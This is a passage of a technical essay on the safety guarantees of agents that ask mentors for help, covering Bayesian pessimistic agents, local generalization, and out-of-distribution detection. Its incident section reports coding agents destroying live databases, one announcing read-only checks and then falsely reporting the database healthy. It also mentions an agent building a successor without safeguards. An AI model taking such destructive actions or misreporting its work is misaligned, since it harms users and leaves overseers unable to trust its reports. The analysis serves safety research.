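Continuous actions cause a more basic problem for the ask-for-help proof, which counts a mistake whenever the agent's action differs from the mentor's. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can estimate some smooth rules to within 1/n after n examples but almost never match them exactly. The proof would then count nearly every step as a mistake. A designer could round steering angles to 100 settings and run a copy of the learner for each setting, but the mentor would have to drive with the same settings.

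### Guarantees based on a model of the world

An agent can also try to learn how the world works, which lets it find actions better than the mentor's. The Bayesian agents below start with a list of possible worlds and a prior probability for each, then update the probabilities as they gain experience. Their guarantees require the true world to be on the list.

Kosoy's agent uses a finite list of hypotheses, each pairing a model of the world with a model of the adviser. It discards hypotheses that have become very improbable. Any action the real adviser might take is safe, so the agent acts on its own only if every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking the same action. Otherwise it delegates to her.

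Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, not the adviser's. Regret grows as the 3/4 power of the planning horizon, and the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, and an adviser who takes the best action at least 10% of the time, the limit on average regret falls below 0.1 only once the horizon reaches about 5 × 10^11 steps, even with the unstated constant set to 1. Doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies that horizon by more than 80.

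Nobody could list ten complete models of a hospital and be confident that one was true. If none is true, they may all wrongly predict that the adviser might take a dangerous action, and the agent would then treat that action as safe.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinite lists of possible worlds, such as every world that a computer could simulate. This makes it much easier to believe that the list includes the true world. The agent also needs a list of possible mentor policies that includes the mentor's actual policy.

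The agent adds up its most probable worlds until they reach a total probability of, say, 95%, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst of them. To decide whether to ask for help, it draws one world and one mentor policy at random according to their current probabilities. It hands control to the mentor if the drawn policy would do better in the drawn world than the agent's worst-case estimate for its own policy by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

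Like the idealized agent Mentee, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent eventually matches or surpasses its mentor and almost stops asking for help, but they give no rate for either result. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event of a given complexity. The designers don't have to name the event in advance. But once a mentor has caused the event, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it again.

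### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this design and no longer requires a model of the mentor. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as −B is possible, for some large number B. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. If B is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −B forever lowers its expected value to about −1.

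Two triggers hand control to a mentor:

1. The safety trigger applies whenever the agent's best expected value is −1 or lower. A mentor then chooses the action for that step.
2. The random trigger lets the agent learn from mentors even when it is confident. On step t, it applies with probability t^(−1/3), and a mentor takes over for a period that slowly gets longer as t grows.

The share of time under mentor control eventually falls to zero, but this can take a long time. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 looks about 100 steps ahead. After a million steps, each step it controls has a 1% chance of randomly triggering a mentor takeover. Takeovers at that point last about 230 steps, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. After 10^12 steps, they are in control about 4% of the time.

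The agent's regret against its best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3). This exponent doesn't get worse as the number of dimensions grows, unlike the one in Plaut and colleagues' theorem. But the mentor in this comparison takes over from the agent's present position, so regret doesn't count damage the agent has already done, and the safety theorem has to cover that damage.

The safety theorem applies to any event that a computer program can recognise. If the shortest such program is K bits long and B is at least 2^(K+C), where C is an unknown constant, the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor does. A larger B extends the protection to later occurrences, though it weakens each time the event happens.

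This makes B enormous for all but the simplest events. Even if C were zero, an event that takes 100 bits to describe would need a B of about 10^30. A larger B also loosens the other limits. If describing the true world takes 1,000 bits, the safety trigger is only guaranteed to apply on no more than about 10^35 steps. The agent may ask far less often in practice. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to show whether designers can find a useful balance between safety and performance.

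| Guarantee | What the class must contain | Can the agent surpass its mentor? | Can a computer run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | The mentor's policy | The proof gives no reason to expect it | Yes, but at great cost |
| Kosoy | The true world and the adviser's policy | Yes | Yes, for small problems |
| Cohen and Hutter | The true world and the mentor's policy | Possibly | Only by approximation, and generally too slowly to use |
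| Ebtekar and Cohen | The true world | Yes, within limits | No |

The Golden Handcuffs agent can surpass its mentors by making better use of what is familiar. It can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve a result that requires doing something no mentor has done, such as performing a better operation that no surgeon has tried. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate their agent, since some research indicates that these networks favour simple explanations, as the ideal agent does. No theorem yet shows that the safety guarantee would hold for the approximation. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without its safeguards, and that a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

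## Whether similar situations call for similar actions

Even with a learnable class, the ask-for-help agent makes some mistakes, and the proof relies on local generalization to limit the harm from each one. When the agent reuses an answer from a nearby state, that action must be almost as safe as the one the mentor would have chosen.

The mentor can choose different actions in the two states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer if they have the same density, location and so on. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy for every spot above 3.05 mm. She treats the two spots differently, but the danger is nearly the same, so an agent that wrongly skips the biopsy for the 3.1 mm spot adds very little risk. The condition would fail only if the danger jumped between similar states, for example if spots above 3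 mm were suddenly far more likely to be cancer.

### What makes a boundary harmless

The X-ray example works because the doctor chose a sensible cut-off. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved more generally that local generalization holds with a constant of 2L if the safety of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance and the mentor always takes the safest action.

To see why, suppose the mentor waits in state s and goes in a nearby state s′. In s′, going is at least as safe as waiting, since the mentor chose it there. Between s′ and s, going can become less safe by at most L times the distance, and waiting safer by at most the same amount. So in s, going is less safe than waiting by at most 2L times the distance. If dangers change gradually, a perfect mentor therefore switches actions only where both are about equally safe.

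A careless mentor can break the condition even when the effects of each action don't change abruptly between states. Suppose waiting is always safe, going causes a catastrophe half the time, and the mentor waits in states below 0.5 on some scale and goes in states above it. If an agent just below 0.5 copies "go" from a state just above, its chance of catastrophe rises from 0 to 50% however close the two states are, so no value of L is large enough.

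If dangers can appear without warning, an agent can fail even when its mentor's policy is very simple. In another proof, Plaut, Zhu and Russell divide a scale from 0 to 1 into equal sections and hide one section in which the usual action is fatal. Everywhere else, the usual action is the only safe one. The mentor departs from the usual action only within that one interval, and policies of this form are among the easiest to learn. Suppose the agent has a million steps and 100 queries, and there are about 10,000 sections. The hidden section comes up about 100 times, but the agent has at most a 1% chance of asking about it. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1%, while the mentor always avoids it.

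### How large L is

In practice, some value of L nearly always exists, so the useful question is how small it can be. If a computer stores every coordinate to three decimal places, any two different states are at least 0.001 apart. Safety can't differ by more than 1, so an L of 1,000 always satisfies the condition.

If two states 0.001 apart differ completely in safety, L is at least 1,000. The limit on added risk is proportional to L. Ignoring d, the logarithm and σ, the limit therefore falls below 0.1 only after (10L)^(2n+2) steps.

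| L | Steps needed for n = 2 | Steps needed for n = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^6 | 10^16 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 10^32 |
| 100 | 10^18 | 10^48 |
| 1,000 | 10^24 | 10^64 |

At ten decisions a second, 10^24 steps would take more than 200,000 times the age of the universe.

Changing the units of distance doesn't help. If the designer uses centimetres instead of metres, L falls by a factor of 100, but the greatest distance between states, D, rises by the same factor. The limit on queries contains D^n, so in two dimensions that term becomes 10,000 times as large.

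A stricter familiarity threshold doesn't help much either. With an L of 1,000, the delivery robot would need a threshold of 0.00001 to limit the risk from each mistake to 0.01. As with an inconsistent mentor, the proof could then no longer rule out that the robot queries the mentor on every step.

The steepest place in the environment determines L, which makes the figures in the table very pessimistic. If a robot works in an open warehouse with one unguarded stairwell, the stairwell's edge determines L, even if the robot hardly ever goes there. To fall, the robot would have to propose the wrong action near the edge and have a nearby record of the mentor taking that action safely. The robot may therefore be quite safe, even though a large L leaves the proof with little value.

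### High reward needs a stronger condition

The guarantee of high reward also requires a borrowed action to lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. Plaut and colleagues define this condition as

‖P(s, π^m(s)) − P(s, π^m(s′))‖_TV ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here P(s, a) is the probability distribution of the next state after action a in state s. The left side is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one set of states. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

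Suppose a robot is driving towards a pillar three metres away, and its mentor steers to whichever side is nearer. When the pillar is almost straight ahead, steering to either side is safe. A robot 1 mm left of centre can safely copy "steer right" from a state 1 mm right of centre, so the safety condition holds.

But steering left and steering right take the robot to different places. If its controls are precise, the possible next positions don't overlap, and the total variation distance is 1. The two states are 2 mm apart, so with distances in metres, L must be at least 500. L must grow without limit as the states get closer to the centre line, so the condition on next states fails, at least if the robot's state is simply its position.

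This follows from the two definitions, and the same thing happens wherever a mentor switches between actions with different effects. A patient who has had a biopsy is in a different state from one who hasn't, so the doctor's harmless cut-off for X-ray spots also violates the stronger condition. Random variation in the results doesn't remove the violation. If half of the robot's possible next positions overlapped, the total variation distance would be 0.5 at the centre line and still wouldn't shrink as the two states got closer.

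The reward guarantee therefore covers far fewer tasks than the safety guarantee under ordinary descriptions of the state. In practice, a robot that passes the pillar on the "wrong" side may arrive just as quickly and lose nothing. But the proof can't rely on that, because the guarantee has to hold for every reward function, including one that gives reward only for being on the left.

The final version of Plaut and colleagues' theorem allows rewards to change abruptly, because it no longer requires a borrowed action to earn a similar reward on the current step. Each mistake loses at most one unit of reward on the step where it happens, and the agent makes few mistakes. For the delivery robot, this adds a loss of about 10 units over a million steps, with the other factors left out.

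### Contact, slipping and edges

Robots encounter abrupt changes mostly when they touch things. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, describe two almost identical falls in which a block lands on one corner. Its centre of mass is slightly to the left of the corner in one fall and slightly to the right in the other, so the block tips in opposite directions and comes to rest in very different states. Its speed also drops to zero almost instantly when it hits the ground.

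To measure how much this hinders learning, they simulated a 10 cm cube rolling like a die on ground of three different stiffnesses. They generated 10,000 rolls for each and trained neural networks to predict the motion. On soft ground, networks with enough data predicted new rolls as well as the ones they had trained on. On stiff ground, they still did worse on new rolls than on training rolls, and long-term prediction took about 100 times as much data.

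Even in the stiffest setting, the cube sank 12 mm into the ground, much further than it would on a real floor. That setting is close to the default in MuJoCo, a simulator that many robotics researchers use. A robot that learns easily in such a simulator may therefore have more difficulty with real contact.

These experiments don't provide a value for L, because they measured how well networks predict motion, while local generalization concerns the safety of actions. A die can land on any face without harming anyone, but abrupt motion matters here when one of the outcomes is irreversible.

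For example, suppose a robot arm is putting a glass down near the edge of a table. Letting go is safe if the glass's centre of mass is over the table, but if it is a millimetre too far out, the glass falls and breaks. Holding on is always safe. If the mentor lets go right up to the edge, no finite L is large enough. Leaving a margin makes the mentor's own actions safer, and also makes them safer for the agent to copy in similar situations. If the mentor lets go only when the centre is at least 2 cm inside the edge, copying that action becomes dangerous only in situations at least 2 cm away. With distances in metres, L is then 1/0.02, or 50. A margin of 10 cm would reduce L to 10 and, in two dimensions, cut the number of steps needed from about 2 × 10^16 to 10^12.

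Motion changes much less abruptly away from contact. The simulated cube follows a smooth path until it lands, and a car 10 cm closer to the one in front can usually brake almost as safely.

The safe speed on a bend depends heavily on the grip between tyre and road. On a flat bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car with a typical dry-road friction coefficient of 0.8 can hold the road up to about 44 miles an hour. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it starts to slide at about 16. A human driver might choose 30 miles an hour on the dry bend, but that speed would make the car slide on the icy one, even though a thin layer of clear ice may hardly change what the car's camera records.

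### Medical images and patient records

Medical images often look alike when the correct diagnoses differ. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, measured this for seven sets of medical scans and four sets of ordinary images. They took 1,000 images at a time, half from each of two classes, and found the closest pair with different labels. Their measure, label sharpness, is 1 divided by the distance between those two images.

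If the mentor always gave the right diagnosis and every wrong one caused a catastrophe, L would equal the label sharpness. If only one wrong diagnosis in a hundred caused a catastrophe, L would be a hundredth of the label sharpness.

Typical values were about 0.00025 for the medical scans and 0.0001 for the ordinary images. The absolute numbers depend on pixel scaling, so the ratio is more informative. Scans with different diagnoses could be about 2.5 times as close together as ordinary images of different things. Konz and Mazurowski point out that a small tumour is enough to change a breast scan's label from healthy to cancer.

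All else being equal, an L 2.5 times as large would multiply the number of steps needed by 2.5^(2n+2), or about 240 in two dimensions and over 2 million in seven. The true ratio could differ because a sample can miss the closest pair, but Konz and Mazurowski found that 1,000 images gave a stable estimate. They also found that networks trained on sharper data were easier to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to an image.

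Patient records raise a different problem, because some of the most important facts in them are yes or no. Sildenafil (Viagra) is safe for most men but can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure in those who take nitrates for chest pain. Suppose a record is a list of yes-or-no entries, and the distance between two records is the square root of the number of entries that differ. Two men who differ only in whether they take nitrates are 1 apart, while two men who differ in four harmless entries are 2 apart. The agent would therefore treat the dangerous difference as the smaller one.

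If the familiarity threshold is 1.5, the agent may prescribe sildenafil to a man taking nitrates because the mentor prescribed it to an almost identical patient. If the threshold is below 1, every new combination of entries is unfamiliar, and there are about 10^30 possible combinations.

Local generalization has to hold for every pair of states, including pairs from small groups of patients, but a model can have high average accuracy and still be wrong about all the men on nitrates.

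### The same command on a different database

Developers usually try changes on a test or "staging" copy of a database before they touch the live one, called production. Wiping the test copy is routine, but the same command can be ruinous in production.

A coding agent accidentally wiped the live database of Wisp, which makes software for publishing blogs, while trying to inspect the database. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published in July 2026, reconstructs the accident from the agent's own log. The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare the database's structure with the one the code expected. For this comparison, Prisma uses a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that it wipes and rebuilds. The agent entered the live database's address for the shadow database too, so Prisma wiped the live database.

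Just before running the command, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that the live database was completely healthy. It had found the login details in a file left over from an earlier debugging session. According to Wisp, without that file the same command would have reached a local database and done no damage.

Less than three weeks after Wisp published its account, another developer lost a live database in the same way. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 deleted all 22 tables by giving Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database's address. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Will Madden, who works on Prisma, blames the design of the tools more than the agents. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) explains that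 one address in the wrong field turned planning a change into deleting a real database.

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live systems behind an online course platform. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in his newsletter alexeyondata, gives a step-by-step account. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a list of them in a "state file". He had changed computers and left that file behind, so Terraform created duplicates of systems that already existed.

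While the agent was removing the duplicates, Grigorev copied over an archive from his old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the live systems. It then ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes everything listed in the state file. The command would have removed only duplicates if the newer file had still been in place, but instead it deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon found a hidden copy and restored the data about 24 hours later.

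Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake that made it unclear which systems were real and which were safe to delete. Grigorev had seen the agent announce the destroy command and let it continue because the plan sounded logical. A request for help might therefore not have prevented the accident.

The agent that deleted PocketOS's data was working on a routine task in the staging environment, according to AI Incident Database (2026). It sent Railway a command to delete a storage volume, which it identified by a string of letters and digits. The volume turned out to be the live one. In Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that people know production and staging are different "even when the API treats them the same". (An API is the interface through which programs send each other commands.)

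These cases suggest that L could be large for software agents. Suppose an agent's state consists of 50,000 characters of instructions, files and logs, and the database's address takes up 50 of them. If distance is the share of characters that differ, two states that differ only in whether the address is the test one or the live one are at most 0.001 apart. If deletion is safe in the test state and certain to be catastrophic in the live one, L is at least 1,000.

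These incidents are evidence that small differences in a software agent's state can matter a great deal, but they don't show how often an agent would mishandle such a difference. Coding agents run a vast number of commands without deleting anything important. In three of the four cases, somebody recovered all or most of the data, so the damage was largely reversible. None of the agents was running the ask-for-help algorithm.

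### Can a better encoding solve the problem?

Plaut and colleagues anticipate this objection. An encoding describes a situation as a list of numbers, and their theorem holds for any encoding that satisfies local generalization. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, they argue, a good encoding would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart, because the two situations would not be similar in the sense that matters. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding, since it uses only the distances to recorded states.

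This makes the condition very easy to satisfy. Adding one number to any encoding to represent the mentor's action, such as 0 for "wait" and 1 for "go", puts any two states in which the mentor acts differently at least 1 apart. Safety can differ by at most 1, and the total variation distance is at most 1, so both forms of local generalization hold with an L of 1. This works for any fixed mentor in any environment, including the robot at the pillar and the agent with the wrong database address.

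But the agent now has to measure distances in this encoding. To measure how far the current state is from a recorded one, it would need to know what the mentor would do in the current state, which is what it is trying to predict. If it could make this measurement, the familiarity test would catch every wrong proposal, and the agent would never make a mistake. Measuring distance therefore now includes the difficulty of telling safe actions from dangerous ones.

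Plaut and colleagues accept that measuring these distances is difficult, but they think it is easier than building a complete, suitable encoding. That is plausible, since the agent only has to judge whether a state is close enough to an earlier one, not describe every way in which situations can differ.

Engineers can also build better encodings for dangers they understand. In *ContactNets*, Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020) trained a network to learn the distance between objects' surfaces, which changes smoothly as the objects approach each other even though their speeds jump on impact. With 60 seconds of real-world data, their method could predict realistic impacts and sticking. In *Learning Contact Dynamics using Physically Structured Neural Networks*, Hochlehnert and Sæmundsson (2021) found that an idealized touch sensor was a key part of making contact learnable. A touch sensor distinguishes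 a gripper that is touching a glass from one that is very slightly away from it, though the two look the same to a camera.

The same approach could work for the other examples. A car could include an estimate of the road's grip in its state, a prescribing system could give known drug interactions extra weight, and a coding agent could have an entry for whether a database is live. A yes-or-no entry is practical to add because it at most doubles the number of situations the agent has to cover. But in each case, someone has to know beforehand which difference is dangerous, so the approach leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of.

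If the agent cannot observe any difference between a live volume and a test volume, no encoding can separate them, just as none could separate the two patients with identical records.

### How many dimensions real data have

The speed of the guarantee depends on n, the number of dimensions, as well as on L. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in 50,176 dimensions, which would make the bounds useless. But nearly all combinations of pixels look like random noise, and real images vary in far fewer ways. The number of independent ways the data vary is called their intrinsic dimension.

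*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) describes how to estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring data points. In three dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by eight, so it contains about eight times as many points. In d dimensions, the factor is 2^d. Researchers find the value of d that best fits how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from each point, then average the results.

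For a simple object, the dimension can be found by counting. Parmar and colleagues describe their cube with 13 numbers, but four of these represent its orientation, which can vary in only three independent ways. The cube's state therefore has 12 dimensions while it is moving. Once it is lying flat on the ground, three are enough, two for its position and one for the direction it faces. With an L of 1 and the other factors left out, the limit on risk takes 10^26 steps to fall below 0.1 in 12 dimensions, but only 10^8 in three. At ten decisions a second, 10^8 steps take about four months.

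The theorem uses the full number of dimensions, but the counting argument behind its limit on queries should work with the intrinsic dimension too. If the states lie on a two-dimensional surface, the number that fit at a given distance from one another grows as it would on a flat sheet, even if the surface curves through a space with thousands of dimensions. The designer would have to know the intrinsic dimension to set the threshold and the number of lessons. Sensor noise complicates this because it changes each pixel's value independently, so at distances smaller than the noise, the data spread out in all 50,176 dimensions.

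A task can be hard even when its data has a low intrinsic dimension. *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning* (2022) found that medical scans generally have a lower intrinsic dimension than ordinary images but are generally harder for networks to learn from. Konz and Mazurowski think label sharpness may explain part of this. In their analysis, a network's error on new images grows in proportion to label sharpness and shrinks as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of training images and d is the intrinsic dimension. With an intrinsic dimension of 20, halving the error would take about a million times as many images.

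Konz and Mazurowski's experiments with six networks broadly supported this pattern. When intrinsic dimension was similar and the number of training images was the same, networks tended to do much worse on the medical scans. They acknowledge that other differences between the data sets could have contributed to the gap. Still, the results suggest that L and n affect how well real networks learn, as well as how strong a worst-case proof can be.

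The same trade-off can make a large difference to the ask-for-help bound. Suppose ordinary images have an L of 1 and an intrinsic dimension of 20, while medical scans have an L of 2.5 and an intrinsic dimension of 15. The limit on risk would fall below 0.1 after 10^42 steps for the images and about 5 × 10^44 for the scans. The scans would need about 500 times as many steps despite having five fewer dimensions.

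## Whether the agent can tell that a situation is unfamiliar

Under local generalization, an old answer is safe to reuse only in a nearby state, so the agent has to know how far its current state is from the ones it has recorded. The proof assumes that the agent measures these distances perfectly. Real systems rely on approximate tests, called out-of-distribution detectors. These can miss an unfamiliar state, so that the agent acts without asking, or raise a false alarm, so that the agent asks about a state that was familiar enough.

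### What each error does to the guarantee

A missed alarm matters only if the learner also proposes the wrong action. When both happen on the same step, local generalization no longer limits the harm, and the added risk can be as high as 1 instead of Lε. Suppose the test misses a share m of the alarms it should raise, at random. By the same reasoning as in the proof, the limit on added risk becomes

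number of mistakes × (Lε + m)

The table applies this to the two-dimensional delivery robot, with an L of 1 and the other factors left out as before.

| Steps | Perfect test | Misses 0.1% | Misses 1% | Misses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 10^12 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 5.01 |

With a perfect test, the limit falls in longer runs because the designer tightens the threshold. A fixed miss rate prevents this, because the number of mistakes keeps growing while the harm from each one stays about the same. For the guarantee to hold, the miss rate would have to shrink about as fast as the threshold, to roughly 1 in 10,000 for a run of 10^12 steps. These are worst-case figures, and in practice many wrong actions in unfamiliar states would do no harm.

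False alarms add no risk, because the agent does what the mentor would do, but they prevent the agent from becoming self-sufficient. If the test raises a false alarm on 5% of steps, the robot asks on at least 5% of steps however long it runs, and each request takes some of the mentor's attention. In a run of 10^12 steps, the random lessons would take up only 1% of steps, so most requests would come from false alarms.

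The designer can tolerate distance measurements that are off by a constant factor, but not a test that sometimes detects nothing at all. If the measured distance is never less than half the true one, each mistake is at most twice as bad, and the robot's limit rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If it is never more than twice the true one, the counting argument allows up to 2^n times as many familiarity queries, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and 128 times as many in seven.

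### When a program can learn what is unfamiliar

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues asked whether a program trained only on familiar inputs can learn to pick out the unfamiliar ones in a mixture of both. The designer knows which combinations of familiar and unfamiliar sources are possible but not which one is real, so the program has to do well in all of them. Fang and colleagues proved that this is impossible in many cases. In the simplest case, both sources can produce the same input, so no rule classifies that input correctly every time.

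Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible even when no input could come from both the familiar and the unfamiliar source. This holds even if there is no limit on how many examples the program can collect before it stops.

An agent cannot always tell from past examples whether a new situation is unfamiliar. Suppose a program has seen thermometer readings of 20.1, 20.4 and 20.9 degrees. Normal readings might fill the whole range from 20 to 21, or they might occur only in narrow bands around those three values, with a faulty sensor producing the readings in between. The examples fit both possibilities, so a rule that accepts readings in the gaps could accept faulty ones, while a rule that rejects them could reject normal ones. More examples would narrow the gaps but not eliminate them.

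Recognizing an unfamiliar situation is harder than learning the mentor's policy. Finite VC dimension is enough to learn a policy from randomly drawn states, but Garov and Chaudhuri's proof uses a case in which a version of the VC dimension adapted to detection is only 1.

An agent can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if they always lie more than a known distance, τ, from the familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri's method accepts an input only if the examples rule out its being unfamiliar. With a known gap of τ, the method accepts any input within τ of an example, as the ask-for-help agent's familiarity test does with its threshold. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects familiar ones less often as examples accumulate. But the examples have to cover the familiar region. If that region is 100 times as wide as τ, it has room for about 10,000 separate neighbourhoods in two dimensions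 and 10^14 in seven.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) points out that some conditions of its impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that this is why detectors do reasonably well on standard tests despite the theorems.

The impossibility theorems concern where an input came from, while the ask-for-help agent only needs to know how far the input is from a recorded state. With a suitable encoding, the agent can calculate that distance using simple arithmetic. Plaut considers it a key open question whether standard detectors are, in effect, measuring distance in such an encoding.

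### What common detectors measure

The most popular detectors seem unable to tell whether a situation is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors built on classifiers, which are networks trained to sort inputs into known categories. Some of these detectors measure how far an input's features, the numbers the network computes just before choosing a category, are from those of the training data. Others measure how unsure the network is about the category.

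A network's features fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones when training did not require the network to learn the difference. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped heavily. A standard distance-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

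Larger networks trained on a thousand categories had the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues gave one detector an unrealistic advantage by training it on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even this detector couldn't clearly separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images using the networks' features, so no detector that uses only those features could either.

Even when the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, a detector has to find it among many irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the distance-based detector's score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best selection for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. Choosing the right features therefore requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like, and a designer who knew that could train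 for them instead.

A network's uncertainty does not reliably show whether an input is unfamiliar. A blurred picture that could be a cat or a dog makes the network unsure even though both animals are familiar. A network that knows only cats and dogs may also confidently call an aeroplane a dog because the aeroplane shares whatever feature the network uses to tell dogs from cats. Li and colleagues found that bigger models, more data and groups of networks that vote did not remove these problems.

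Measuring distance is right for the ask-for-help agent, so half of this criticism doesn't apply to it. The remaining problem is which space to measure distance in. A network's features are the obvious choice, but training shapes them to separate the cases that mattered during training, so two states that differ in a new and dangerous way may have almost the same features.

### The coin that moved

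Researchers have seen this happen in an agent playing the video game CoinRun. The player starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agent ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies skilfully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the experiment as an example of an AI agent learning the wrong general lesson.

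The agent could not have learned from training which goal was right, because "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand wall" had always earned the same reward. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had seen the coin at random positions within just the last 20% of the level later found it anywhere. To make such a change, though, the designer has to know which detail to vary.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent could ask for help. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. At any step, the first agent could request the mentor's action and then take back control. The paper compared several rules for when to ask, over 1,000 levels. Under five of them, the agent asked when it seemed unsure which action to take. Two others used an anomaly detector called Deep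 SVDD, applied either to the screen image or to the agent's internal features.

The agent did better with every rule than with no help. However, with the rules based on uncertainty, it asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. Asking at random, with the same probability on every step, worked significantly better than these rules and about as well as the anomaly detectors.

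To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more alarm rules directly on the levels with moved coins, which no real designer could do in advance. The rule that received the screen image triggered requests for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that received only the agent's internal features triggered them on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, having learned to do so near ledges, where coins often lay. Both rules scored extremely well, but the second apparently couldn't detect where the coin was. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal features did not represent the coin at all. The agent had never needed to represent it because the wall had always marked the same spot.

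Plaut describes a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026) in which the mentor, once asked, keeps control for the rest of the level. The baseline this time was an agent that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over control. Deep SVDD and a detector based on disagreement within a group of networks did no better than this baseline, but two simple rules did. Under one, the agent asks for help when the probability of its most likely action is below some threshold. Under the other, which did best, the agent asks with a fixed probability on every step, whatever is happening in the game.

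The two studies are more consistent than they seem. The rule that performed best in the 2026 study is the random rule from the 2024 study, except that the mentor does not hand back control. Sophisticated detectors did not outperform it in either study.

Asking for help at random works because the time an agent has spent on a level is a clue to whether the level is unfamiliar. If the agent asks with probability 0.001 at each step, it has a 5% chance of asking on a level it finishes in 50 steps and a 63% chance on one where it wanders for 1,000. The mentor therefore takes over mainly on levels where the agent is stuck at the wall. Plaut warns that this succeeds only because going to the wrong place in CoinRun is harmless. If touching the wall were fatal, most of the requests would come too late. He suggests making the wall fatal as a next step.

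The experiments cover a single game and an unusually subtle change, a few yellow pixels in a different place. The agents also learned nothing from the help they received, but the ask-for-help algorithm does learn from its random lessons. A candidate policy of going to the wall would lose weight whenever the mentor turned back for the coin. So the algorithm might learn the right goal even with a poor detector, if its early mistakes were survivable.

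### An alarm based on irreversibility

Faults in a robot's body change the way it moves, which may be easier to notice than a misplaced coin. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested an alarm for such faults. One small network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another learns to predict the previous state from the next one. The alarm compares how accurately the two networks predict each movement. Some normal movements, such as a foot striking the ground, are hard to predict, and the researchers hoped that this difficulty would affect both networks and cancel out.

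One study tested a new alarm for unfamiliar situations on six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander and a walking humanoid, with ten agents trained on each. A third of the way through a run, it introduced noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in all the readings or a stuck motor. The alarm ranked first among 15 detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the best detector from earlier research.

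But the backward network added no measurable benefit. An alarm that used only the forward network had almost the same AUROC, did slightly better on another measure of accuracy and detected faults about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version. The improvement over older detectors seems to come from more ordinary choices, such as averaging the score over 20 steps and comparing it with the normal score at the same point in a run.

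Even a positive result would not have produced a detector of irreversible mistakes, because "irreversibility" here means that a movement looks statistically different when played backwards. A robot that walks normally off a dock may trigger no alarm until it falls, and one that stumbles and recovers may trigger several.

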